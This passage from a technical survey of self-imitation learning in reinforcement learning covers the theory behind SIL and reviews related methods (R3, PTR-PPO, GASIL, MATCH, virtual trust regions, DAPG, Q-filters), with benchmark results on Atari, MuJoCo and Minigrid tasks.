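The theoretical argument starts from the optimal action value Q\*(s,a), the expected return of taking action a and then behaving as well as possible. No policy μ can do better on average, so

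$$Q^*(s,a) \ge \mathbb E_\mu[R\mid s,a].$$

If a past return R is higher than Q, the current estimate of Q\*, the estimate must be too low, and the agent should raise it. A lower return is no reason to reduce the estimate, because the agent may have made a good move and then a bad one. The natural loss is therefore ½((R − Q)₊)², which Oh and colleagues call lower-bound Q-learning.

To turn this into losses for an actor and a critic, they use a form of reinforcement learning that adds α times the policy entropy to the reward. There, the optimal policy and values satisfy Q = V + α log π. Substituting this into the loss and differentiating gives

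$$-\left(\alpha\nabla\log\pi(a|s)+\nabla V(s)\right)\Delta_+, \qquad \Delta = R - V(s) - \alpha\log\pi(a|s).$$

The first term raises the probability of the recorded action, and the second raises the critic's estimate. As α approaches zero, Δ becomes R − V, the gap SIL uses.

The derivation explains the form of the two losses but not their relative weights. The policy term is multiplied by α, so it vanishes in the same limit that produces the SIL gap. Yet in the Atari experiments, the policy loss has 100 times the weight of the value loss. The argument also doesn't extend neatly to PPO, and Oh and colleagues acknowledge that SIL's theoretical connection to PPO is weaker than its connection to A2C.

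The inequality applies to the average return over many episodes, but SIL uses the return of a single episode. This is harmless in a deterministic environment, even if the agent acts randomly, because repeating the actions of a lucky episode would earn the same return again. In a random environment, a single return can exceed the highest average return the agent could achieve.

Suppose one door always leads to six coins, and another leads to a chest that is equally likely to hold zero or ten. The chest holds five coins on average, so an agent is right to pick the first door nearly every time, and its value estimate is then close to six. The gap between return and value estimate is about zero for the first door and about four for a full chest. SIL ignores the times the chest is empty, so the chest's average clipped gap is about two, whereas clipping the gap based on its average return would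 give zero. At this point, SIL would therefore imitate only the inferior choice. Tang (2020), in *Self-Imitation Learning via Generalized Lower Bound Q-learning*, points to the same bias, which gets worse as returns become more variable.

Even a valid lower bound on an action's value doesn't show that the action is best. In the corridor game, going left is worth at least two coins, but if the agent has never found the five coins on the right, SIL can imitate only the left-hand route.

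### Keys, doors and apples

Oh et al. tested SIL's effect on exploration in Key-Door-Treasure, a small grid world where the agent needs a key to open the door to the treasure. A2C spent a long time stuck on a policy that opened the door but didn't go on to the treasure. A2C learned faster with a novelty bonus of β/√N(s), where N(s) is the number of visits to state s and β scales the bonus. SIL was faster still, with or without the bonus. Once the agent had opened the door by chance, SIL quickly taught it to do so regularly, which gave it more opportunities to find the treasure.

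A second version put two apples near the start, each worth one point, and gave the agent 50 steps. The best policy collects the apples, the key and the treasure, but many agents learned to collect only the apples. Only SIL combined with the novelty bonus consistently found the best policy. The bonus made the agent more likely to reach the treasure, and SIL made it repeat that success.

The apples are a deceptive reward of the kind that causes premature convergence, and SIL alone did not reliably overcome them. *Memory Based Trajectory-conditioned Policies for Learning from Sparse Rewards* (2019) later trained a policy to follow a stored trajectory, given as input, and then explore at random from the end of that trajectory. The agent practises a varied set of trajectories, so its exploration doesn't depend on a single route.

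### Atari games

In Montezuma's Revenge, A2C often found the key, but its average score stayed close to zero. The SIL agent learned to get the key soon after first finding it and went on to open the door. Since A2C had found the key too, poor exploration alone can't explain why A2C failed.

Oh and colleagues ran SIL on seven games known to be hard to explore and compared its scores with published results for three agents that use count-based novelty bonuses. A separate evaluation on 49 games included the same seven. The table gives both sets of SIL scores, A2C's scores from the larger evaluation, and the highest score among the three count-based agents.

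| Game | A2C | SIL, 49-game evaluation | SIL, hard-exploration experiment | Best count-based agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 6 | 1,100 | 2,500 | 273 |
| Private Eye | 211 | 661 | 8,684 | 200 |
| Gravitar | 329 | 1,874 | 2,722 | 1,600 |
| Frostbite | 340 | 6,290 | 6,439 | 5,214 |
| Hero | 28,008 | 33,157 | 33,069 | 28,000 |
| Freeway | 0 | 32 | 34 | 33 |
| Venture | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,400 |

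SIL beat all three count-based agents on six of the seven games in the hard-exploration experiment, or on five using SIL's scores from the larger evaluation. But the count-based agents were built on different learning algorithms, and Oh and colleagues read one agent's scores from published plots. The comparison shows that SIL was competitive with novelty bonuses of the time, but not which would help more if added to the same agent.

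The two SIL columns differ greatly in some games. The score falls from 2,500 to 1,100 in Montezuma's Revenge and from 8,684 to 661 in Private Eye. The only listed difference in settings is the correction for prioritised replay, which was 0.1 in the hard-exploration experiment and 0.4 in the larger evaluation. The weaker correction gives surprising successes more influence, as in the corridor example, so it may well explain the higher scores. But Oh and colleagues don't report an experiment that varies only this setting, and chance differences between runs could also be large in games with so few rewards.

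In Venture, the SIL agent never received a positive reward during training, so its buffer never held a success to imitate. One of the count-based agents scored 1,400 because its bonus rewarded it for visiting new states even when the game gave no reward. *Self-Imitation Learning from Demonstrations* (2022) extends SIL so that successes can also come from demonstrations.

SIL improved on A2C across a broad range of the 49 games. After 50 million steps, its median score was 138.7 per cent of a human player's, compared with 96.1 per cent for A2C. SIL did better than A2C on 35 games, including 11 of 14 that are hard to explore, and beat human experts on 29, compared with 23 for A2C. It also helped in many games where ordinary exploration works well. In Gopher, for example, it raised the score from 9,359 to 23,304. Oh and colleagues observed that agents in such games sometimes get a very high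 score by chance, and that SIL learns from it immediately.

The importance-weighted comparison method, ACPER, had by far the lowest median, at 46.8 per cent, but it did well in some games. It scored 31 in Freeway, where A2C scored 0, and 3,113 in Enduro, where SIL scored 1,205. But it was very unstable, and in Q\*bert it scored only 657, compared with 17,605 for A2C and 104,976 for SIL. Importance weights evidently don't always prevent an agent from learning from rare successes, although this version was much less reliable than SIL.

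SIL lowered the score in some games. In Star Gunner it fell from 57,372 to 31,309, in Demon Attack from 18,331 to 10,141, and in James Bond from 399 to 311. In a few games, including Star Gunner and James Bond, the agent learned fast and then stopped improving until Oh and colleagues weakened the imitation. The published scores don't include that improvement because they use a single setting for all 49 games.

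### Simulated robots and delayed rewards

Oh and colleagues also added SIL to PPO and tested it on six tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with ten random seeds. It improved on PPO in three of them (Swimmer, Walker2d and Ant). The tasks reward the agent for its progress at every step, so it has less need to remember rare successes. To test whether this limited SIL's benefit, the researchers withheld the rewards and gave the agent their sum every 20 steps. Both methods did worse, but SIL's lead over PPO grew.

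"Self-Imitation Learning" tuned several of SIL's settings, including the learning rate, separately for each robot task, so its results show what SIL can do after tuning. Tang later used the paper's code to compare PPO with and without SIL again on four robots, with five seeds and reward delays of up to 20 steps. PPO generally did better with SIL, which supports the original finding.

Longer delays gave a different result. *Learning Self-Imitating Diverse Policies* (2018) also used the code from Oh and colleagues, but in one of its experiments the agent received the entire reward at the end of the episode. In another, each reward had a 90 per cent chance of being hidden. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the score for PPO, then the score for PPO with SIL.

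| Task | Ordinary rewards | 90% of rewards hidden | Reward only at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 3,401 / 3,973 | 2,047 / 565 | 252 / 257 |
| Humanoid | 4,149 / 3,610 | 1,159 / 1,126 | 532 / 530 |
| Humanoid standing up | 100,000 / 189,000 | 114,000 / 149,000 | 44,000 / 49,000 |
| Hopper | 2,252 / 1,983 | 2,264 / 1,387 | 354 / 563 |
| Swimmer | 68 / 120 | 37 / 50 | 21 / 17 |
| Double pendulum | 8,694 / 6,250 | 8,826 / 6,563 | 344 / 405 |

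When the reward came only at the end of each episode, SIL added little to PPO, and both scored far below their results with ordinary rewards. With most rewards hidden, SIL did worse than PPO on four of the six tasks. The comparison isn't exact, because the SIL scores come from the best settings for each task and the PPO scores from one fixed group of settings. This should have favoured SIL, so its poor results are harder to dismiss.

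The paper attributes the weakness to credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions led to a reward. If the whole reward comes at the end, every action in a good episode is followed by the same reward, including the unhelpful ones. SIL's stored return reflects how well the episode went, but not which actions helped. A critic could help separate them, but it has to learn from the same late reward.

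Discounting probably adds to the problem. With Oh and colleagues' discount factor of 0.99, a reward 20 steps away keeps 82 per cent of its size, but one 1,000 steps away keeps only 0.004 per cent. The first actions of a long, successful episode therefore have almost no return to make them worth imitating.

### Bounds that improve with the policy

A stored return also goes out of date. Suppose an agent once went right in the corridor game, made three safe moves and then stepped through a side door. SIL records a return of zero for going right and ignores the transition from then on. But if the agent has since learned to finish the corridor from that point, the first part of the failed episode is now worth imitating.

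Tang's generalised version can use such episodes. It counts only the first n recorded rewards and then adds the critic's estimate of what the current policy would earn from there:

$$Q^*(s_0,a_0) \ge \mathbb E_\mu\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\dots+\gamma^{n-1}r_{n-1}+\gamma^n Q^\pi(s_n,a_n)\right].$$

An agent that follows an old policy for n steps and then the current one can't do better than the optimal policy, so the bound holds for any n. If the current policy can earn four coins from the point reached in the failed episode, the undiscounted bound for going right is four instead of zero. As n grows without limit, the bound becomes the one that Oh and colleagues used. A smaller n lets the agent learn from unfinished episodes and reduces the noise from relying on one complete return, but it also makes the method depend on the critic, whose estimates may be too high.

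Tang also analysed how quickly value estimates settle when an algorithm mixes three kinds of update. Let w₁ be the weight of the ordinary one-step update, w₂ that of the lower-bound update, and w₃ that of an n-step update that uses old data without importance weights. The weights add up to one. Each round of updates multiplies the largest error by at most

$$w_1\gamma + w_2 + w_3\gamma^n.$$

A smaller factor means faster learning. The ordinary update alone has a factor of γ. The lower-bound update has a factor of one, so it guarantees no progress by itself, and any guaranteed speed-up comes from the n-step update. With γ = 0.99 and n = 5, the mixture beats the ordinary update only if the n-step weight w₃ is at least about a quarter of the lower-bound weight w₂. The lower-bound update controls the direction of the bias. Tang proved that the final estimates lie between the values of a certain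 mixture of the current and old policies and the optimal values.

The experiments gave better results than this theorem would predict. Tang added the five-step lower-bound loss to TD3, an actor-critic method for robot control that reuses old data. This version had no separate n-step update, so w₃ was zero and the theorem guaranteed no speed-up. It still scored 642 on a running task, compared with 274 for TD3 alone and 246 for TD3 with ordinary five-step updates. On a standing task, the scores were 979, 487 and 749. On a walking task, however, it scored 731, below both TD3 alone (793) and TD3 with ordinary five-step updates (925). Each score is an average over only three seeds.

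Using complete returns, as in the original SIL, was less dependable in these experiments. It raised TD3's score on the standing task from 487 to 748 but lowered it on the walking task from 793 to 398. With PPO, complete returns worked better for the Ant robot, while five-step bounds worked better for Humanoid. The five-step loss did little for DDPG, TD3's predecessor. Tang suspects this is because DDPG already overestimates action values, so a loss that only raises them can't help much.

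Prioritised replay was important for some of these gains. Without it, the five-step version's score dropped from 642 to 424 on the running task and from 979 to 634 on the standing task, though it rose slightly on the walking task and on Ant.

Another extension, self-imitation advantage learning, applies the idea to methods such as DQN that learn action values and have no separate policy network to train by imitation. It rewards the agent for actions whose past returns were unexpectedly high. This raises their estimated values, so the agent chooses them more often. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* lists it among the methods that build on SIL.

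### Imitating episodes that missed their goal

SIL performed poorly on simulated robot-arm tasks where the goal changes between episodes. *Episodic Self-Imitation Learning with Hindsight* (Dai, Liu and Bharath, 2020) used four tasks: reaching a point, pushing an object, picking it up and placing it, and sliding it to a target. The agent receives a reward of −1 at every step until the gripper or object is within a small distance of the goal. The table shows percentage success rates near the end of training, averaged over five seeds.

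| Method | Reach | Push | Pick and place | Slide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 7.0 | 3.3 | 7.7 |
| PPO with SIL | 22.5 | 7.1 | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| PPO with SIL and hindsight | 100 | 6.6 | 3.5 | 27.6 |
| PPO with episodic self-imitation | 100 | 98.4 | 98.6 | 81.2 |

Dai and colleagues attribute SIL's failure to a shortage of successful episodes to imitate. This fits the three harder tasks, where PPO also rarely succeeded, but not the reaching task, where PPO without SIL reached 100 per cent success and adding SIL slowed learning. Changing goals can't be the whole explanation either, because SIL learned faster than PPO in a simple grid world with a different target in each episode.

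Their own method creates successes in hindsight. If the arm was supposed to push an object to one place but pushed it to another, the algorithm relabels the episode as though the second place had been the goal. It recalculates the rewards, keeps the steps whose return is now higher than before, and clones them with the new goal as part of the input. The weight of the cloning loss is the fraction of steps kept. The weight starts high, when the agent seldom reaches its real goals, and falls as the agent improves.

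Adding hindsight to SIL left the pushing and picking tasks unsolved, so hindsight alone wasn't enough. The episodic method also differs from SIL in using complete recent episodes instead of individual transitions from a buffer. It has no long-term memory of successes, so its results are evidence for imitating the agent's own behaviour but not for storing rare episodes. The method also requires tasks in which any outcome could have been the goal, unlike Atari games, where an agent can't relabel a loss as a win.

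The test for higher returns helped on most of the tasks. When Dai and colleagues removed it, success rates on reaching, pushing and picking first rose and then declined, as the agent kept imitating relabelled episodes that were worse than its current performance. On the sliding task, where real successes were rarest, the agent learned faster without the test.

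## What other forms can the pull toward good trajectories take?

SIL pulls the policy toward past successes through an extra cloning loss. Other methods include the successes in PPO's updates, turn them into a reward, or use them to build a reference policy that the new policy must stay close to. Still others clone external demonstrations, which can help when the agent has no successes of its own.

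### Replaying successes with importance weights

*Rewarded Region Replay (R3) for Policy Learning with Discrete Action Space* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2024) adds a buffer of up to ten successful episodes to PPO. When the agent's latest episode fails, PPO also trains on a stored success. Each recorded step enters the clipped objective with an importance weight. Large weights make training unstable, so R3 discards any step whose weight reaches a limit, usually 2.

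This limit determines how far one success can move the policy. If an action had probability 0.10 when the agent recorded it, replay can raise that probability to about 0.20 before the step drops out. Raising it further takes a new success, recorded at the higher probability. Going from 0.001 to 0.5 would take about nine such doublings, compared with about 35 updates on fresh successes under PPO's usual clipping.

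The limit leaves small weights unchanged, so a success that the policy is now unlikely to produce still has almost no effect. R3 reduces this problem by replaying a success soon after it occurs, before the policy has had much time to change.

R3 also drops an episode from the buffer when too many of its steps exceed the limit, which happens when the policy has already made its actions much more likely. An episode the policy has moved away from stays in the buffer because its weights are small. An episode whose actions all had high probabilities may never be dropped, since a probability above 0.5 can't double. Li, Ma and Wang warn that the agent could overfit to such an episode.

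Li, Ma and Wang tested R3 on Minigrid, a collection of small grid worlds, with a reward only for reaching the goal. In DoorKey, where the agent must first find a key and open a door, R3 did better than both PPO and Double DQN, and its lead grew with the size of the grid. On a grid of size 8, training took 1 hour 14 minutes with R3, 59 minutes with PPO and 4 hours 44 minutes with Double DQN. In Crossing, where the agent must find a gap in a stream of lava, R3 did better than PPO but worse than Double DQN. They suggest that successes are easy to find in Crossing, so remembering them matters less.

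The full method also uses separate, more random networks to find successes when the buffer is empty, and these could explain some of its lead. But a version with only the buffer also beat PPO on DoorKey.

### Ranking trajectories by how unusual they are

An earlier method, PTR-PPO, stores trajectories of every quality and replays some more often than others. Liang, Feng and colleagues (2021) tested three ways of ranking them: by the largest absolute advantage in the trajectory, by the average absolute advantage, and by how many standard deviations the total reward lies from the average. A trajectory here is a stretch of 4 to 16 steps, often much shorter than an episode.

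The third ranking ignores the sign of the difference, so it favours unusually bad trajectories as well as good ones. If the clumsy agent replayed 100 typical episodes of the corridor game in proportion to this priority, the single five-coin episode would make up about 9 per cent of the draws, up from 1 per cent, but the nine failures would make up half.

PTR-PPO multiplies together the importance weights of all the remaining steps in a trajectory. A correction keeps the product below 1.8 with the settings used in the experiments, but nothing stops it from shrinking. If each of 16 recorded actions has become 20 per cent less likely, the first action's advantage is reduced to 3 per cent of its original value.

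The researchers compared PTR-PPO with PPO on six Atari games, with five runs per game.

| Game | PPO | PTR-PPO, ranked by reward | PTR-PPO, ranked by average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 2,000 | 26,117 | 24,990 |
| Bowling | 15.3 | 28.2 | 29.6 |
| Breakout | 3.9 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| Name This Game | 1,189 | 1,458 | 1,430 |
| Q\*bert | 290 | 625 | 654 |
| Up'n Down | 1,193 | 5,093 | 3,932 |

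PTR-PPO replaced eight of PPO's ten passes over new data with passes over replayed data, so extra training passes can't explain its lead. But ranking trajectories by reward was no better overall than ranking them by advantage, so the gains may have little to do with replaying successful trajectories in particular. The runs were also very short, at 160,000 steps. By comparison, Oh and colleagues trained A2C for 50 million steps in Q\*bert, where it scored 17,605. PTR-PPO sped up early learning, but we can't tell from these runs whether it prevents a later plateau.

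HP3O, a newer method introduced in *Enhancing PPO with Trajectory-Aware Hybrid Policies* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), focuses more directly on success. It keeps a buffer of recent trajectories and adds the one with the highest return to the random sample for each update. A variant also measures returns against this best trajectory instead of the critic's estimate. Under this variant, once the agent in the corridor game has found five coins, a two-coin episode has an advantage of 2 − 5 = −3, so each trip down the left corridor makes the next one less likely. The effect lasts only while the five-coin episode stays in the buffer, which removes the oldest trajectories first. On simulated control tasks, HP3O matched or beat other on-policy methods, though Liu and colleagues concede that Soft Actor-Critic may still reach higher final returns on most tasks.

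In *Reusing Past Samples in Proximal Policy Optimization*, Montenegro, Venturelli and colleagues (2026) point out that most papers on this topic present complete, tuned methods, which makes it hard to tell what reusing old data contributes. For a more controlled comparison, they keep the data from a fixed number of recent batches and leave the rest of PPO almost unchanged.

One of the two versions divides an action's current probability by its average probability under all the policies that produced the stored data. This reduces large weights, but successes that the current policy is unlikely to repeat still have little weight. Suppose two past policies gave an action probabilities of 0.5 and 0.005. If its current probability is 0.5, a sample from the second policy would ordinarily have a weight of 100, but averaging reduces this to about 2. If its current probability is 0.005, a success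 recorded by the first policy would ordinarily have a weight of 0.01, and averaging raises this only to about 0.02.

Montenegro and colleagues also prove lower bounds on how much an update improves the policy. The bounds contain penalties that the update can't reduce, and they conclude that the policies that generated the stored data should stay close to one another. This is reasonable for reusing ordinary data but conflicts with keeping a rare success from a policy the agent left long ago.

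### Rewarding the agent for resembling its best episodes

Good episodes can also supply a reward. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016), a discriminator network learns to distinguish an expert's behaviour from the agent's, and the agent earns reward for making the two hard to distinguish. *Generative Adversarial Self-Imitation Learning* (GASIL) replaces the expert's demonstrations with the agent's own highest-return episodes.

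In GASIL, the discriminator's output D(s,a) estimates the probability that a state and action came from the current policy and not from the buffer. PPO then maximises the modified reward

$$r^\alpha(s,a) = r(s,a) - \alpha\log D(s,a).$$

If the pair occurs with frequency d_B in the buffer and d_π under the current policy, an ideal discriminator gives a bonus of

$$-\log D = \log\left(1+\frac{d_B}{d_\pi}\right).$$

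The bonus is zero for behaviour that never occurs in the buffer, 0.69 for behaviour that is equally common in both, and 2.4 for behaviour that is ten times as common in the buffer. The agent gets the bonus at every step, even if the environment gives a reward only at the end of an episode. The bonus also depends on which states the agent reaches, so it can reward an action that brings the agent back to a successful route. A cloning loss on recorded actions doesn't guide the agent back once it has left the route.

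But the bonus works through the ordinary policy gradient, so it has less effect on rare actions. Suppose the buffer holds one five-coin episode and the policy goes right with probability p. Ignoring later steps and differences in episode length, the bonus raises the logit for going right at a rate of αp(1 − p)log(1 + 1/p). The rate is 0.22α at p = 0.1 and only 0.007α at p = 0.001. Cloning the same action would raise the logit at rates of 0.90λ and 0.999λ, respectively.

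GASIL helped PPO avoid one kind of premature convergence. In a simple two-dimensional world, an agent had to collect valuable objects and avoid others that carried a penalty. PPO quickly settled on collecting one object. PPO with GASIL learned more slowly at first but eventually collected two, which was still short of the best possible result. Both agents had found the same good episodes at the start, so the difference came from how they used them.

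On simulated robots in MuJoCo, GASIL improved on PPO in most tasks, and in all of them when rewards arrived only every 20 steps. It also beat SIL and plain cloning on most tasks, with ten runs per method. The researchers searched over several settings for each task, and buffer size affected the results. On Walker2d, a buffer of 500 steps gave the discriminator too few examples, while one of 5,000 steps included worse episodes. Buffers often contained several different ways to succeed, which a policy with a single Gaussian action distribution can't imitate reliably.

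### Matching states with optimal transport

*Match or Replay* compares the agent's behaviour with its best episode without training a discriminator. For tasks with frequent rewards, its MATCH method uses optimal transport, which measures the difference between two distributions by the least movement of probability needed to turn one into the other.

Suppose the best episode visited positions 1, 3 and 5 along a line, and the latest episode visited 1, 2 and 9. Each position holds a third of its episode's total mass, and the goal is to move the latest episode's mass onto the best episode's positions over the shortest average distance. The best plan moves the mass at 1 to 1, at 2 to 3, and at 9 to 5. The distances are 0, 1 and 4, so the average is 5/3. Matching 2 with 5 and 9 with 3 would raise the average to 3. In the best plan, position 1 adds nothing to the average, position 2 adds 1/3 and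 position 9 adds 4/3, so position 1 is the most similar to the best episode and position 9 the least.

MATCH applies this calculation to the full state descriptions and uses cosine distance, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. The Sinkhorn algorithm approximates the calculation to keep it manageable for long episodes. PPO then trains on some batches drawn at random from the latest episode and on others that favour the states most similar to those in the best episode.

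PPO's update never uses the best episode itself, and the similarity scores are based on states, not actions. If the clumsy agent's best episode went down the right corridor, MATCH would make PPO train more often on other visits to that corridor. Most of those visits end in failure, so they could lower the probability of going right even faster. MATCH is therefore better suited to tasks where the agent already reaches useful states and gets informative rewards in them.

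Across ten MuJoCo tasks, with seven random seeds each, MATCH did better than PPO and PPO with SIL. It also beat the 2018 method from *Learning Self-Imitating Diverse Policies* on most tasks, although that method was competitive on Walker2d and Humanoid. MATCH performed best when it prioritised similar states in only 10 to 30 per cent of batches.

For sparse rewards, the companion method REPLAY trains PPO on stored successes as if they were new data. It keeps the ten best trajectories and samples one uniformly at random. The agent trained on a stored trajectory 30 per cent of the time in most PointMaze tasks, where it navigates a maze to a goal that changes between episodes. REPLAY clearly outperformed PPO and the other self-imitation methods on all five PointMaze tasks.

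It also beat PPO in five arenas of Animal-AI, a three-dimensional world seen only from the agent's viewpoint. The agent had to find a goal in the open, behind a wall, in a tunnel, behind movable boxes or on top of a wall. PPO sometimes reached the goal but failed to learn from it. SIL did even worse, although the researchers had adapted it to use a history of recent observations.

Replay still needs another method to find the first success. *Match or Replay* combined REPLAY with random network distillation, a novelty bonus, on three Atari games. The combination scored 4,363 in Gravitar and 3,589 in Solaris, compared with published scores of 3,906 and 3,282 for the bonus alone. In Venture, where SIL had scored zero, the bonus alone scored 1,859 and the combination 1,813. These gaps are small, and the comparison with published scores doesn't control for differences between implementations.

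### Staying close to a better policy

The methods above store trajectories, but an agent can also store past policies. PPO limits how far each update moves from the policy that collected the latest data. *Learning to Constrain Policy Optimization with Virtual Trust Region* (Le, George and colleagues, 2022) argues that if that policy is poor, staying close to it can keep the next policy in the same local optimum.

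Their method adds a second reference, called the virtual policy. The agent stores the network parameters of up to N past policies, with N between 5 and 40 in most experiments. A small attention network gives each stored policy a weight, and the weighted average of their parameters defines the virtual policy ψ. The update then maximises

$$\hat{\mathbb E}\left[\rho\hat A-\beta\left((1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}\|\pi_\theta)+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\psi\|\pi_\theta)\right)\right].$$

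The weight α depends on which reference looks better for each recorded action. The method estimates each reference's return as the action's advantage times the ratio of its probability under that reference to its probability under the old policy. It then sets

$$\alpha = \frac{e^{R(\psi)}}{e^{R(\psi)}+e^{R(\text{old})}}.$$

If an action has an advantage of 2 and the virtual policy is twice as likely to take it as the old policy, the estimates are 4 and 2, and α is 0.88. The same estimates train the attention network to favour useful past policies.

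The virtual policy's penalty moves each logit in proportion to π_ψ(a) − π_θ(a), just as a cloning loss would if the buffer held actions chosen by the virtual policy. The pull therefore doesn't vanish when the current policy has made an action rare. But it applies only in the states of the latest batch and depends on the rewards in that batch. If no recent episode in the corridor game reached the five coins, the attention network can't learn from the data to give more weight to an old policy that could reach them.

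Le and colleagues tested the method on three classical control tasks and then on two Minigrid tasks with sparse rewards. In Unlock, where the agent has to find a key and open a door, only the virtual-policy method and one other learned useful behaviour within 100,000 steps. In UnlockPickup, which adds an object to pick up, the virtual-policy method completed about 90 per cent of episodes after a million steps, more than any other method. When they tested saved policies from Unlock, the virtual policy usually performed better than the old one, as the argument for the method requires.

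The next table shows MuJoCo scores averaged over five runs of ten million steps. TRGPPO is a version of PPO that adapts its clipping range. The plain average weights every stored policy equally.

| Task | PPO | TRGPPO | Plain average | Learned virtual policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,753 | 2,811 | 4,942 | 6,173 |
| Walker2d | 5,278 | 5,009 | 5,056 | 5,120 |
| Hopper | 2,968 | 3,713 | 3,430 | 3,620 |
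| Ant | 3,421 | 4,796 | 4,570 | 4,673 |
| Humanoid | 3,375 | 6,242 | 353 | 4,848 |
| Humanoid standing up | 155,494 | 162,185 | 71,308 | 195,404 |

The learned virtual policy beat PPO on five of the six tasks, but TRGPPO, which has no memory of past policies, beat it on three. The plain average almost failed on the two humanoid tasks, where the attention network had learned to favour older policies. On nine Atari games, the learned version's median score was 66 per cent of a human player's, compared with 53 per cent for PPO.

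Some of the gain from pulling toward good trajectories may come from slower, steadier updates rather than a return to better behaviour. Beukman and colleagues later ended a plateau with a simple moving average of recent policies, including bad ones. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses a similar moving average as the reference for language models.

### Cloning demonstrations with a fading weight

An agent that has never succeeded can borrow someone else's successes. Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, trained a simulated hand with 24 joints on four tasks. Their method, DAPG, first clones 25 demonstrations and then adds a cloning term to the policy gradient. In iteration k, every demonstrated action gets the weight

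$$w_k = 0.1\times 0.95^k\times \max \hat A,$$

where the maximum is the largest advantage in the current batch. Cloning therefore scales with the size of the rewards, which makes its strength easier to set. The factor 0.95^k halves about every 14 iterations and falls to 7 per cent after 52, so the demonstrations guide early learning without holding back a policy that has caught up with them.

Cloning alone usually failed. In the hammering task, for example, the hand often picked up the hammer but seldom swung it near the nail. The table gives the simulated hours of robot experience each method needed to reach a 90 per cent success rate. The shaped reward gives hand-designed feedback on progress, while the sparse reward is mostly given only for completing the task.

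| Task | DAPG, sparse reward | No demonstrations, shaped reward | No demonstrations, sparse reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a ball | 5.8 | 98 | never |
| Hammer a nail | 6.1 | 50 | never |
| Open a door | 4.7 | 16.2 | never |
| Turn a pen | 3.3 | 96 | 322 |

Both methods use natural policy gradient, so the comparison doesn't measure an improvement over PPO. The pen demonstrations came from a policy already trained at length by reinforcement learning with a shaped reward, and the 3.3 hours exclude that training.

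Later work tested DAPG outside its original setting. *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) applied it to real robot hands. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Corrective Demonstrations and a Low-Cost Sensor* (2022) used it to train a policy on the ball-moving task in the original region, 0.3 metres wide. The policy succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time there, near the demonstrations, but only 69 per cent in a region 0.5 metres wide.

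Fading weights are still in use. *EaDex* (2026) trains two robot hands with PPO and gradually reduces the rewards for matching demonstrations, because fixed weights can make the policy overfit noisy examples. But *SCAPE* (2021) points out that the right schedule is hard to know in advance, and that a lower weight still favours the bad demonstrated actions along with the good ones.

### Cloning only what the critic prefers

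A filter can reject bad demonstrations one action at a time. Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, cloned an action only if the critic valued it above the policy's own choice:

$$Q(s,a_{\text{demo}}) > Q(s,\pi(s)).$$

This rule, called a Q-filter, switches cloning off wherever the policy seems to have found something better. It can also reject the first step of a better plan. For the clumsy agent in the corridor game, going right is worth only 0.5 coins because the agent makes mistakes later, while going left is worth 2, so the filter would reject a demonstration of going right. It could still accept the safe moves farther along the right corridor. Once the agent had learned those, going right would be worth more than 2 and would pass the filter. SIL would accept going right immediately, because it compares the critic's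 estimate with the five coins that the recorded episode earned.

Nair and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated robot arm that stacked blocks. They combined it with DDPG, which reuses old data, and with hindsight relabelling. With 100 demonstrations and a reward only for a finished tower, the arm stacked three blocks in 99 per cent of attempts. Without demonstrations it never succeeded, and cloning followed by ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded 1 per cent of the time.

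In a harder task with four blocks, the arm earned a reward for each block in place. Without the cloning loss, but with the demonstrations still in the replay buffer, the arm learned to place one more block and then stopped, because continuing risked knocking the tower over. The cloning loss got it past this local optimum, and the complete method succeeded 91 per cent of the time.

The filter sped up learning with three blocks but didn't consistently help with taller towers. *SCAPE* notes that switching cloning on and off can make the gradients oscillate. In the experiments in *Learning Complicated Manipulation Skills via Deterministic Policy with Limited Demonstrations* (2023), the filter always did worse than a smoothly fading weight, possibly because the critic is unreliable early in training.

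A recent alternative is to weight demonstrations by their estimated advantage instead of accepting or rejecting them. *AWLS* (2026) compared the two approaches for fine-tuning a robot policy already trained by cloning. Keeping only the better half of the demonstrations improved on cloning, but weighting all of them worked best, raising the success rate from about 55 to 62 per cent. Randomly shuffling the same weights among the actions removed the improvement, so the gain depended on giving the right actions more weight.

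### How the methods compare

The last column of the table counts only comparisons with PPO.

| Method | What it stores | How the signal enters the update | Where it beat plain PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| R3 | Up to ten successful episodes | PPO loss with importance weights, discarding large ones | DoorKey and Crossing in Minigrid |
| PTR-PPO | Short trajectories, good and bad | PPO loss with capped importance weights | Five of six Atari games clearly, in very short runs |
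| GASIL | Highest-return episodes | Extra reward from a discriminator | Most MuJoCo tasks, and all those with delayed rewards |
| MATCH | States of the single best episode | More frequent training on similar new states | Ten MuJoCo tasks |
| REPLAY | Ten best trajectories | PPO loss that treats them as new data | Five PointMaze tasks and five Animal-AI arenas |
| Virtual trust region | Parameters of past policies | Penalty for moving away from their weighted average | Two Minigrid tasks, five of six MuJoCo tasks, and the median over nine Atari games |
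| DAPG | Outside demonstrations | Cloning term with a fading weight | Not compared; beat natural policy gradient on four hand tasks |
| Q-filter | Outside demonstrations | Cloning of actions that the critic prefers | Not compared; the full method beat DDPG with hindsight on block stacking |

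## When does imitating past successes deepen the lock-in?

Most of these methods treat a high return as a sign of good behaviour and make that behaviour more likely. This can make premature convergence worse if the agent's best episodes so far come from a minor reward that is easy to reach, from luck, or from many repetitions of one solution.

### An easy reward fills the buffer

The survey *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes self-imitation as passive exploration, since it reinforces only what the agent has already found. If the clumsy agent in the corridor game has never found the five coins, its best episodes are trips down the left corridor for two coins. Cloning those episodes makes the five coins harder to find. For example, if cloning cuts the agent's trips to the right from 10 per cent of episodes to 1 per cent, five-coin episodes become ten times rarer.

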